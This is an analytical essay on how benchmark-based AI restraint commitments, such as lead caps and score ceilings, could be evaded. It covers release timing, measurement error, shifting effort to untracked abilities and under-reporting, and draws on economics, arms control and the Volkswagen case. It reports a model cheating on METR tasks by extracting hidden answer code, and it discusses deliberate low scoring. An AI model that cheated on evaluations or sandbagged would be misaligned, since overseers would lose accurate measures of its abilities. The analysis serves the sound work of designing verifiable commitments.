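The figure of 15 wrongly assumes that the lead passes to a different company every time. Epoch's September 2026 table also contains 17 record-setting models, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Fable 5, but eight of them were OpenAI models that replaced other OpenAI models. The lead moved between companies only nine times in a little over two and a quarter years, or about four times a year. If the frontier had advanced only then, a 2-point margin would have allowed about 8 points a year, well below the actual growth.

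A 2-point cap would also have delayed most of the big leaps, many of them OpenAI's. On the same figures, at least ten of the 17 record-setting models scored more than 2 points above the best rival model at the time. The widest gap was o1's, at 7.5 points.

But the lead changed hands at that rate when the companies had no reason to take turns. Under a cap, a company with a finished model ready would release it as soon as its rival released one, and both would do better to split a large advance into several small releases. If the lead changed hands eight times a year instead of four, the annual limit would rise from 8 points to 16. In the extreme case, A could release a model scoring 152 in the morning, B one scoring 154 at noon, and A one scoring 156 in the evening. To prevent this, the drafters could also require 90 days between advances of the frontier, which would allow about four steps,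 or 8 points, a year, however many models the companies had ready.

### Leads too small to measure

These calculations all treat scores as exact. In Epoch AI's September table, Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 (90 percent interval 159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9). The 0.8-point lead is far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. In June, the news site ProPakistani reported Fable 5 ahead by 161 to 160, but GPT-5.5 Pro led by 161.3 to 161.0 in Epoch's July table. The order changed twice in three months as Epoch revised its estimates, so a company could move above or below a cap without releasing anything.

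Lawyers for the companies would probably ask that the cap apply only when a lead is statistically clear. If the errors in the two scores were independent, a clear lead at the same 90 percent level would have to be about 4.4 points, twice the average step between recent records. To be clearly more than 2 points ahead, a model would need a measured lead of about 6.4 points. Only two of the 17 record-setters, o1-mini and o1, had one. Many models take the same tests, so their errors are probably somewhat correlated, and a smaller lead might be enough. Even so, requiring a statistically clear lead would reduce the number of releases the rule catches from at least ten to very few.

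The problem is worse for the *time horizon*, a measure from the research organisation METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model can complete with a 50 percent success rate. METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and cautioned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16. If a rival's horizon were known to be exactly 10 hours, the best estimate for Mythos Preview would be at least 60 percent longer, but the lead would not be clear because the interval includes 10. For a clear lead, the rival's horizon would have to be below 8.5 hours. If horizons double every four months, going from 8.5 to 16 hours takes more than three and a half months, about as long as o1 stayed on top of Epoch's index. A developer could therefore be that far ahead before the rule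 applied. Uncertainty about the rival's horizon would lengthen the period further.

Such a rule would also reward imprecise measurement. A company that ran a quarter as many test questions would roughly double the sampling error in its score, which would let it hold a larger lead without a clear breach. The drafters could instead require a company to show that its model is clearly within the cap. With a 2-point margin and the same errors, the model would then have to score about 2.4 points below the best rival. More testing would now help the company, but it would have agreed to a much stricter limit than the stated margin.

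### Waiting for a rival's launch

A company that can't lower its score can still wait for a rival's to rise. Epoch's table gives two examples of how short the wait might be, although no cap was in force and nothing suggests that the companies chose their release dates with one in mind. In the first, OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 with a lead of 2.3 points over the best rival model. Google released a new version of Gemini 1.5 Pro the next day, which cut the lead to 1.6 points. If leads had been capped at 2 points, OpenAI would have been in breach for only a day.

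On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. OpenAI's lead was 1.2 points if Opus 4.6 counts as a rival model already on the market, and 3.2 if it doesn't. Compliance would have depended on which company released its model first that day. A cap would give either company, once it had a finished model, a strong incentive to learn or guess when its rival was about to release. Delaying a release by a day or a week would satisfy the promise but do almost nothing for safety research.

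### Whether staying second slows anyone down

Defenders of a one-sided cap can accept that a follower stays close behind and still argue that restraint matters, because it avoids the dramatic advances that alarm competitors and show them what is possible. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's management declared a "code red" within weeks. Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude that year fits this argument, though the rush began anyway once ChatGPT was out.

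But a close follower can also speed the leader up, unless it is so close that staying ahead costs more than it earns. Suppose the leader earns an extra $10 million for each week it is alone in front, and a new model costs $50 million to release. If the follower needs 20 weeks to catch up, each new model earns an extra $200 million, and the leader only has to release one every 20 weeks to stay ahead. If the follower needs seven weeks, a new model still earns more than it costs ($70 million), but the leader has to release one every seven weeks. The leader loses money by renewing its lead only if the follower catches up in less than five weeks.

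A company under a zero-margin cap with strong models in reserve might be that close, and its promise could then even discourage the leader. But real companies also release models to keep existing customers and to avoid falling behind third parties, so the leader would probably carry on. The history of Epoch's index gives the defenders little support. The Decoder noted that the steps between leaders have become smaller as well as faster since GPT-4. Yet Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, compared with 6 with the earlier kind. Progress can therefore speed up while leads get shorter and steps get smaller, though these figures can't show that close competition caused the acceleration, because the new technique may explain all of it.

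The defenders' reply is strongest for a company that could get far ahead of its rivals. On Epoch's data of 1 September 2026, no company was in that position. Anthropic's best released model was less than a point ahead of OpenAI's, so if Anthropic alone had promised to stay level with its best rival, the promise would have held back almost nothing. If both companies had made this zero-margin promise, the frontier would have stayed at 162.5 until another company passed it. The nearest outsider, the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 5.2 points behind, a gap it would close in about four and a half months if it advanced at 14 points a year.

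## Gaining on abilities the benchmarks do not track

A company that has reached the limit on its score still has researchers, computers and customers, so it can work on abilities that the score leaves out. Suppose a lead cap uses an index of maths and science questions, and the company spends the next year training its model to operate a computer for hours without supervision. The index may barely move while the model becomes far more useful, and possibly more dangerous. Nobody has falsified the score, which still measures maths and science as well as before.

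This section calls an ability *tracked* if a commitment's metric measures it and *untracked* otherwise. A cap on tracked abilities could shift effort to untracked ones, or it could slow progress on both. Economists have studied the closely related problem of how to pay employees when their employer can measure only part of their work.

### Paying teachers for test scores

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses the dispute over paying teachers for their pupils' test scores as an illustration. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill basic skills and neglect creative thinking and good writing, which the tests did not measure.

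Which side is right depends on whether time spent on basic skills makes higher-order thinking harder or easier for the teacher to teach. If it makes it harder, perhaps because the school day is too short for both, the two tasks are *substitutes*. If it makes it easier, perhaps because fluent readers learn to argue faster, they are *complements*.

In a simple version of the model, the best reward for an extra unit of tested skill is B₁ − γB₂. Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of one more unit of tested and untested skill, and γ (gamma) is the amount by which a unit of one skill increases the effort needed to add to the other. If both skills are worth 1 and γ is 0.5, the best reward is 0.5. If γ is −0.5, the best reward is 1.5, which is more than the tested skill is worth by itself, because rewarding it also encourages teachers to teach the untested one. The calculation assumes an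 error-free test and teachers who would teach some of the untested skill without a bonus.

Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that when tasks compete for a worker's attention, an employer can encourage one by rewarding it or by reducing the rewards for the others. A school that stops paying teachers for test scores therefore frees them to spend more time on everything else. A cap on tracked abilities likewise frees developers to spend more time on untracked abilities, which the people who drafted the cap would not want.

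### A cap on one of two abilities

The argument carries over to an AI developer that chooses a level of tracked capability *t* and untracked capability *u*. Suppose it maximises

a·t + b·u − ½(t² + u² + 2γtu), with t ≤ T.

The developer earns *a* for each unit of tracked capability and *b* for each unit of untracked capability. The rest of the expression is its cost, γ lies between −1 and 1, and *T* is the cap. Adding a little to *u* earns *b* and costs u + γt, so the developer keeps adding until the two are equal. When the cap binds, *t* equals *T*, which gives

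u = b − γT.

The table shows two cases. The values of *a* and *b* differ between the two only so that both developers start with one unit of each capability.

| | Abilities compete (γ = 0.5) | Abilities grow together (γ = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per unit, a = b | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Tracked and untracked before the cap | 1.0 and 1.0 | 1.0 and 1.0 |
| Tracked after a cap of 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Untracked after the cap | 1.2 | 0.8 |

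In both cases the cap removes 0.4 units of tracked capability. If tracked and untracked abilities compete for the same computing power and staff, the developer gains 0.2 units of untracked capability, which offsets half of that reduction. If the abilities grow together, the cap also holds back 0.2 units of untracked capability. The second case would apply to a developer whose reasoning training improves all abilities at once, because doing less of that training would make the untracked ones more expensive to build.

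Even when the abilities compete, the cap lowers total capability from 2.0 to 1.8. But a unit of untracked capability may be more dangerous than a unit of tracked capability. If it is twice as dangerous, total danger is t + 2u, and the cap leaves it at 3. If it is three times as dangerous, the cap raises total danger from 4 to 4.2. In general, the cap increases total danger when untracked capability is more than 1/γ times as dangerous as tracked capability. The same ratio appears in the school model, where the best reward for test scores becomes negative once the untested skill is worth more than 1/γ times the tested one.

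The model holds *b* fixed, but a real cap might raise it. Companies that can no longer compete on the tracked score may compete on something else, which would raise the earnings from untracked abilities. A cap could then increase untracked abilities even when they benefit from tracked ones. In the case where abilities grow together, an increase in *b* from 0.5 to 0.8 would leave the developer with 1.1 units of untracked capability under the cap, more than it had before.

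### Chicago schools and missile launchers

In 1996 Chicago's public schools attached serious consequences to a standard test of reading and maths. Pupils in certain grades needed a minimum score to move up, and schools with too few pupils at the national norm went on probation. *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2005) compared the results with earlier trends in the city and with other large Midwestern districts.

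Reading and maths scores rose sharply. But younger pupils did no better on a low-stakes state exam, and Jacob's analysis of individual questions suggested that the gains came from test-specific skills and greater effort by pupils. Teachers also shifted away from science and social studies, which carried no such consequences, so tested and untested subjects evidently competed for classroom time. An AI developer may face a milder version of this conflict because it can buy more computing power, while a school can't easily lengthen the day.

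Chicago rewarded the tracked ability, while arms control provides an example of a cap. In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an interim agreement as part of the first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). It froze the number of launchers for long-range ballistic missiles for five years. Launchers were mostly silos and submarine tubes, which satellites could count. The agreement did not limit the number of warheads each missile carried.

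The United States was already replacing single-warhead missiles with the Minuteman III, which could carry three warheads and send each to a different target. By 1975 it had Minuteman IIIs in 550 silos, which could therefore hold 1,650 warheads instead of 550 with the same number of launchers. The Soviet Union deployed its own multiple-warhead missiles during the same decade.

The agreement did not cause the American programme, because the first Minuteman IIIs had entered service in 1970. But it shows how much a limit can miss when it covers only what is easy to count. It probably also made adding warheads to each missile more attractive, because adding launchers was no longer an option. In the model, that would be a rise in *b*. The two governments tried to close the gap in 1979 by signing SALT II, which limited missiles with multiple warheads, but the US Senate never approved the treaty.

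### How closely benchmark scores move together

If a model that improves at maths nearly always improves at everything else, a cap on maths would restrain the rest too. Researchers usually test for this with *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. If the tests all ranked and spaced the models identically, that sum would capture 100 percent of it.

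*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), an early large analysis, covered 77 base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) from 21 families on eight benchmarks. The first principal component of their scores captured nearly 80 percent of the variation, and the first three captured about 97 percent. The second emphasised maths and programming, and the third mainly programming. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used for training.

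Scores on newer and more varied tests are less closely related. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from late 2025, used benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores, and filled in missing results from similar cases. Its first component captured only about half of the variation in scores, although every benchmark shown in its table had a positive weight on that component.

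The second component was only borderline significant, but it had a recognisable pattern. Models that scored high on it were good at *agentic* tasks, in which a model carries out many steps on its own, such as office work or operating a computer, but relatively weak at vision and advanced maths. It was named "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

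Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the first component captured 90 percent of the variation among 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks. On a set of four benchmarks, its share fell from 92 percent for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 percent for those released from September 2024 on, when reasoning models arrived.

The apparent decline would matter for a cap because it would mean that tracked and untracked abilities are becoming less correlated. But the later period contains only four models, so the first component must capture at least a third of the variation even if the scores are random, and one unusual model can change the result substantially. Scores on some of the tests were also close to the maximum by then, which leaves little variation to correlate. Krakauer treats the result as descriptive and does not claim to have confirmed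 a second factor.

### Why correlation does not reveal the sign of γ

Tracked and untracked capabilities can rise together even when they compete. In the first column of the table, a developer that earns 1.5 per unit builds one unit of each capability. If the market grows and it earns 3 per unit, it builds two units of each. An observer comparing the models from before and after the growth would find that both capabilities had doubled, although γ stayed at 0.5. A cap on tracked capability would still push effort toward untracked capability.

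Most published correlations between benchmarks compare models from different years and of very different sizes. This is a serious problem because a model from 2019 will lose to one from 2025 on almost any test, which raises the correlation between tests. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but warned that a wide range of release dates tends to inflate such figures.

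Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to remove part of the effect by accounting for model size. Across 4,395 models and 19 multiple-choice tasks, the average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns then estimated the expected score on each task from model size and correlated the differences between actual and expected scores. The average correlation fell to 0.48, and a few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated.

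This is closer to what the drafters of a cap need to know, since it compares models with similar resources. The remaining 0.48 suggests that many abilities do support each other. It could also reflect resources other than size, such as better or more training data, which would raise all the scores. Results on multiple-choice puzzles may also be weak evidence of abilities such as running a long research project.

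Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, so a developer that improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs its own work, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do everything. A cap on tracked scores would be fairly effective in the deep world. In the contingent world, it would not affect untracked abilities if each ability had its own budget, but it would speed up progress on them if the developer moved people and computing power to them from tracked abilities.

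The Claude pattern is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic focused on agentic programming and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths as a result. Epoch AI sees stronger evidence in the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data, though that spending might also produce broad improvements.

The research suggests that a severe cap on a broad index would probably slow many untracked abilities, because developers have rarely made large advances in one area alone. But companies can change the mix of abilities they develop, and a company that had reached the cap would have a new reason to do so. None of these studies measures how far a company could shift that mix. A developer could find out by training two models with the same computing power, moving part of the training from tracked to untracked tasks in one of them, and comparing the results.

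### How the ECI combines scores

Adding benchmarks to the metric leaves fewer abilities untracked, but a tracked ability can still advance under a cap, depending on how the metric combines the scores. If the metric is a plain average of three tests and the cap is 70, a model that scores 80, 60 and 70 is at the cap. If the first test covers programming, the developer could still raise that score to 95 by letting the other two fall to 50 and 65, which keeps the average at 70.

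The Epoch Capabilities Index does not average scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. They assume that each model *m* has a single capability C, and that each benchmark *b* has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. In their results, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, the formula predicts 17 percent for GPT-4 and 93 percent for GPT-5.

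Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Models tested on different benchmarks could still be compared through other models tested on both sets. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would not change the predictions, so they fixed one benchmark, WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI's published index uses the same approach on a different scale and now includes 41 benchmarks.

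The two models with an average of 70 would usually get different results under this method. Suppose all three tests have a slope of 1, with difficulties set so that a model with a capability of 0 should score exactly 80, 60 and 70. The more balanced model then gets 0. The specialist gets about −0.08, the capability of a model that should score roughly 79, 58 and 68. Its estimate is slightly lower because its best result lies where the curve is flattening, so the extra points there raise the estimate less.

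A cap based on this index would therefore leave the specialist a little more room than a cap on the average. The index also responds weakly to gains at the bottom of the curve. If two benchmarks have equal slopes, an extra point on one where the model is expected to score 50 percent moves its estimated capability more than eight times as much as an extra point on one where it is expected to score 3 percent. Early progress on very hard tasks would barely raise the index, although for some dangerous abilities that is the progress a regulator would most want to notice.

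The single number predicts most individual scores fairly well. Ho and colleagues report that it explains 71 percent of the variation in scores on the average benchmark with more than 25 results. It also explains 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, while individual benchmarks with enough data explain a median of 62 percent. This is some evidence that the index reflects abilities beyond its own tests, though these models too were released over several years.

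Some of the prediction errors differ by company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, an image-based benchmark. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. They also acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe a model, and that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would effectively double its weight.

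The second component described in "Claudiness" is, by construction, unrelated to the first, which roughly matches what the index measures. A developer's models could in principle become much better at agentic work and somewhat worse at vision and maths while their general score stayed the same. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for software engineering and maths. Capping these as well as the general index would make some of these trades harder, but it would not cover an ability that none of the three indices measures.

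### AI research as an untracked ability

The untracked abilities that matter most for restraint add a lot of risk and are valuable to a developer even if it can't advertise them. The ability to automate AI research meets both conditions. It speeds up work on every other ability, and the developer can use it internally without releasing or selling anything. In the model, *b* would be high from the start.

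A developer could also undo a pause after it ends. Suppose a score ceiling holds a developer's score flat for a year in which it would otherwise have risen 14 points, roughly the recent annual rise in the index. If the developer spends that year doubling the speed of its research, it could gain 28 points in the year after the ceiling ends. After two years, it would be where it would have been with no ceiling and no faster research. Its public score would have stayed flat throughout the first year, so other parties might have thought the agreement was working.

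The general index would partly capture such a change, because it includes SWE-bench Verified and other programming tests, and programming is a large part of AI research. If research ability depends mostly on skills that the index tracks, capping the index would also hold back automation. But research also involves choosing questions, designing experiments and noticing when a result is wrong. A company can also improve automation without changing the model, by giving it better internal tools or reorganising work around it.

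The developers' own figures suggest rapid change. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* covered a June 2026 report in which Anthropic also called for a verifiable way to slow or pause frontier development worldwide. The Decoder's headline put the share at over 90 percent. Both figures come from Anthropic, and outsiders cannot determine from them how much faster research has become.

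One reason Anthropic gave in the same report is that human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more code. This is an example of *Amdahl's law*, the principle that the parts of a process that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole can get. Suppose a project takes 50 hours of writing code and 50 hours of reviewing it. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the project takes 55 hours instead of 100, which is about 1.8 times as fast.

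The next improvement could then come from a skill that programming benchmarks do not test. If AI halved the review time, the project would take 30 hours instead of 55, a further speed-up of about 1.8 times, even if the model's score for writing code stayed the same. The Decoder reports that Anthropic sees itself on a path where such gains continue, people still set the direction, and a company of 100 people could eventually do the work of 10,000 or more.

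A commitment could track automation directly, such as by limiting the share of code that AI writes. But a company could lower that share by having employees make small edits and counting the result as human work, with almost no loss of speed. The time a standard project takes from start to finish would be a better measure, because it reflects the effects of review and internal tools. To check it, outsiders would have to watch the company's researchers at work and would need a comparable figure from before AI did much of the programming.

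## Reporting less than a model can do

Even when a metric tracks an ability, a company can keep its score down by *under-reporting*: obtaining or publishing lower scores than its model can achieve, or staying silent about a stronger model. For example, if a lead cap lets a company release any model that scores up to 152, and its new model can reach 155 in the best available set-up, the company could appear to comply by reporting a score of 152 or lower.

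The company could put little effort into elicitation and truthfully report the 151 that a hasty test produced. It could test the model carefully in several reasonable ways, get results between 151 and 155, and publish the lowest. It could publish no result, so outsiders could not show that the model is over the limit. Or it could keep the model for its own staff and release a weaker one. A developer could also make a model score low on purpose, but none of these four methods requires that.

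An investigator would find some of these easier to prove than others. A company that published the lowest of five results still has the other four in its files, but one that never tried hard to get a high score has no higher result to hide, and its employees may sincerely believe the low one.

No AI developer is known to have underreported a model's capabilities to satisfy a restraint commitment. No public commitment specifies a benchmark score, so no developer has yet had that reason to publish a low one.

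### Two settings that nearly tripled a score

Weak elicitation can happen by accident and have a large effect. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent on it, which puzzled the company because the model had solved open problems in mathematics.

*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes much of the model's low initial score to the harness, the software around the model during the test. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long. OpenAI then kept the reasoning and summarised long records instead of cutting them, as it does in its own products. On the benchmark's public games, the score rose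 from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

OpenAI investigated the low score because it expected a higher one and had strong reason to want it. Under a score ceiling of 20 percent, it would have had good reason to accept 13.3 percent as the model's true level. It could have done so without falsifying anything or even suspecting that the figure was wrong. OpenAI also said it had seen this kind of mistake on a public benchmark before. A company that wants low scores may therefore only need to leave other people's errors uncorrected.

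### Several honest scores for one model

Careful testers can also get very different scores for the same model. The table shows results for two OpenAI models, with 95 percent intervals where the testers gave them.

| Measurement | Choice made by the testers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 score of GPT-6 Astra | Same simple harness for every company's models | 62.7% |
| | Harness with OpenAI's own memory features | 99.9% |
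| Time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | Cheating counts as failure | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| | Attempts with cheating left out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| | Cheating counts as success | Over 270 hours |

ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark, published the first two figures in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* when the model came out in September 2026. Under its Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. Its Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long sessions, much as OpenAI had done in July. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter harness to measure how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it.

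A developer under a lead cap or a score ceiling would prefer to report 62.7 percent, and it could defend that choice by noting that the benchmark's makers use this harness for comparisons. But 99.9 percent is the better estimate of what the model can do on these games. The developer couldn't use cost to justify reporting the lower score either, since that run cost about $26,000 and the 99.9 percent run cost about $19,000.

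OpenAI had made no such promise and put the 99.9 percent on its launch page. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread was 99.9 percent for Astra against 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the second figure came from the Standard harness. This made the gap between the models look like 92 points, when it was 55 with both on the Standard harness. A company under a lead cap would be tempted to do the reverse and compare its own model's Standard score with a rival's score from a more favorable harness. If a rival's model scored 70 percent with its own developer's features, Astra would trail it by 7.3 points using Astra's Standard score but lead it by 29.9 using the 99.9 percent.

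The time horizons in the table come from METR (2026) and are the task lengths at which the model succeeds half the time. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

METR usually counts attempts in which the model cheated as failures, which probably makes the estimate too low because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do. Leaving them out avoids both errors but removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and the upper end of the interval then reaches 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR regards none of the three estimates as robust. It instead relied on other benchmark scores and the general trend to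 judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

A developer under a ceiling of, say, 24 hours would choose the 11.3-hour estimate, and could easily defend that choice because the figure comes from METR's standard method. The highest estimate is about 24 times as long. If horizons double every four months, that difference amounts to about a year and a half of progress. The rule also gives a model a lower score the more it cheats, so a developer close to its ceiling would have less reason to reduce the cheating.

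### Results and models that stay inside the company

METR did this work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. They informally agreed that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. But METR warned that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. If a restraint commitment relied on reports made on these terms, a company that benefited from low scores could block a report that its model had scored well.

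Some models never reach a public test. LMArena, which runs the widely followed Chatbot Arena leaderboard, has a policy of listing only generally available models. Suppose a company's best released model scores 152 and the one its researchers use scores 166. At the recent rate of about 14 points a year, the company is about a year further ahead than readers would infer from the public scores.

Whether this breaks a promise depends on the wording. If a lead cap covers only released models, the company has complied and can use the stronger model to speed up its own research. If the cap also covers unreleased models, the company is in breach, but outsiders have no way to tell. *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project's proposals for American regulation, suggests measuring capability with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index. It adds that auditors would have to see evaluations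 of internal models, and that companies might still try to game the index.

### Why companies publish good news

The main objection is that customers and investors reward high scores, so a company that hides its best results hurts itself. An economic theory of disclosure supports this objection. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) analysed a salesman who may withhold facts about a product but not lie. If buyers can tell when he is withholding something, they assume the worst, so his best response is to disclose everything. Milgrom credited the economist Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

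Suppose three companies have models that can score 150, 155 and 160, and customers know these three scores but not which company has which. If nobody publishes, customers expect 155 from each model, so the company with the 160 publishes. Customers then expect 152.5 from each of the other two, so the company with the 155 publishes as well. Customers can now infer that the third company has the 150, even if it publishes nothing.

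A low score may reflect only a poor test, so a company whose model really can't do better than 151 has no simple way to prove it. An overseer who wants low scores therefore can't count on the same process working in reverse, with the company that has the weakest model publishing first and silence suggesting a strong model. If the overseer assumed the worst about every low score, it would punish honest companies along with the others.

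Milgrom also assumed that the buyer can tell when information is withheld, and left the opposite case for later work. The assumption nearly holds for customers, who notice when a company launches a product without the usual scores. But an overseer may not know that an unreleased model exists.

### Customers on one side, an overseer on the other

A published score reaches both audiences at once. Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein (1988), in *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets*, studied a similar problem, in which a company's financing contract reveals something about its prospects to both investors and a competitor. Earlier models had concentrated on outcomes in which companies with different prospects reveal them by choosing different contracts. Gertner and colleagues found that when there is a second observer, the reasonable outcomes often involve *pooling*, where all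 the companies choose the same contract and neither audience can tell them apart.

A simple example shows how pooling could also arise with test scores, though their model is not about scores. Suppose a company's new model is equally likely to be strong or weak. Customers would pay $200 million in total for a model they know to be strong, $100 million for one they know to be weak, and $150 million if they can't tell. If the overseer learns that the model is strong, it imposes a delay that costs the company $100 million. A company with a strong model then keeps $100 million if it publishes the score and $150 million if it doesn't. A company with a weak model also does better by not publishing, so neither publishes.

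If the delay cost only $30 million, the company with the strong model would publish, because it would keep $170 million. In this example, it publishes whenever the delay costs less than the $50 million it gains commercially by proving its strength. The overseer can change the result by treating silence as a breach and imposing the $100 million delay on any company that publishes nothing. Silence would then be worth only $50 million, so both kinds of company would publish.

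Uncertainty about the audience can have a similar effect. In *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the finance professors Philip Bond and Yao Zeng consider a company that doesn't know whether its audience will like or dislike what it discloses, for instance because the reader could be an investor or a regulator. A risk-averse company may disclose moderate news but stay silent about extreme news. They cite a study in which the top-ranked business schools were the least likely to publicise their rankings. A developer with an exceptional result might likewise say nothing until it knows how the government will react.

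Companies that ask their governments for protection against cheap imports provide better evidence. They must show that the imports have injured them, so low profits help their case, although the same figures may worry investors. Jones (1991), in *Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations*, found that managers of American companies made accounting choices that reduced their reported income during the investigations. In Canada, the reduction was 6.3 percent of the previous year's assets, according to *Earnings management during antidumping investigations*.

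Godsell, Welker and Zhang (2017), in *Earnings Management During Antidumping Investigations in Europe*, found the same behaviour in the European Union, and more of it when the accounts directly affected the size of the tariff. A restraint commitment that named a score would link the restraint to the score just as directly. An article from Queen's University's Smith School of Business adds that private companies did this more than public ones, whose share prices give them a reason to report high profits. So the second audience restrains companies, as the objection predicts, but mainly those that depend on it for money at the time.

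The Canadian research also suggests that stock market investors were not misled by the low figures. A company loses less by reporting low figures if investors can see past them, or if AI customers can try the model themselves. In the earlier example of a company whose delay would cost $100 million, each published point was worth $10 million in sales, so hiding more than 10 points did not pay. If customers rely mostly on their own trials and a published point is worth only $2 million, hiding up to 50 points would pay, though a gap that large would be obvious to anyone who used the model.

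The commercial motive is therefore strongest when buyers rely on published scores and the delay at stake is short, and weakest for a model the company does not plan to sell. A company can show such a model privately to investors, who may welcome it, without publishing a score.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented selective publication by AI developers has raised their models' reported scores rather than lowered them. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, which determines the models' ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that a few developers had tested many private versions of a model and published only the score of the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before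 releasing its Llama 4 models.

Picking the best of several results raises the expected score by luck, even if all the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues estimated the gain by simulation but give inconsistent figures of about 100 points from 10 versions and about 50 points from 20. They also entered two identical copies of one model on the live leaderboard, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

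LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the size of the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions vary. It estimated that a developer that tests 50 versions gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. It noted that the scores of the identical copies differed by no more than chance would explain. It also denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for.

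The objection about chance is fair, and it makes 11 points more believable than 100 for versions of equal quality. But Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, argued that an earlier reply from the operators had avoided the most interesting problem, which is that developers could still test dozens of versions and publish only the best score. LMArena did not dispute that private testing took place, and it regards helping developers find their best model as a good thing.

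This is evidence that developers will use private tests to choose which score the public sees. It includes no example of a developer choosing a lower score, but the leaderboard had no penalty for high scores, so developers had no reason to. A company under a score cap could use the same system to release the version that scored 1,059 and withhold the one that scored 1,097.

If a company instead chose a lower-scoring version, and its score was low only by chance, new votes would correct the score after release. If the version really was weaker, its published score would be accurate, and the company would have kept its promise about released models while holding a stronger one in reserve. The public score would be misleading only if the company tested one version and sold another, which Singh and colleagues warn the leaderboard could not rule out.

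### Volkswagen on the road

Volkswagen is the best-known case of a regulated company making its measured figure look low. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused it of installing software in diesel cars that detected official emissions tests. The emission controls worked fully only during the test, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

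The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, exposed this fraud while trying to show that diesel cars could meet strict American emissions limits in ordinary driving. It commissioned engineers at West Virginia University, who in 2013 drove two Volkswagens and a BMW with portable measuring equipment on board. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times, while the BMW mostly stayed within it. Yet both Volkswagens passed when California's regulator tested them in its laboratory.

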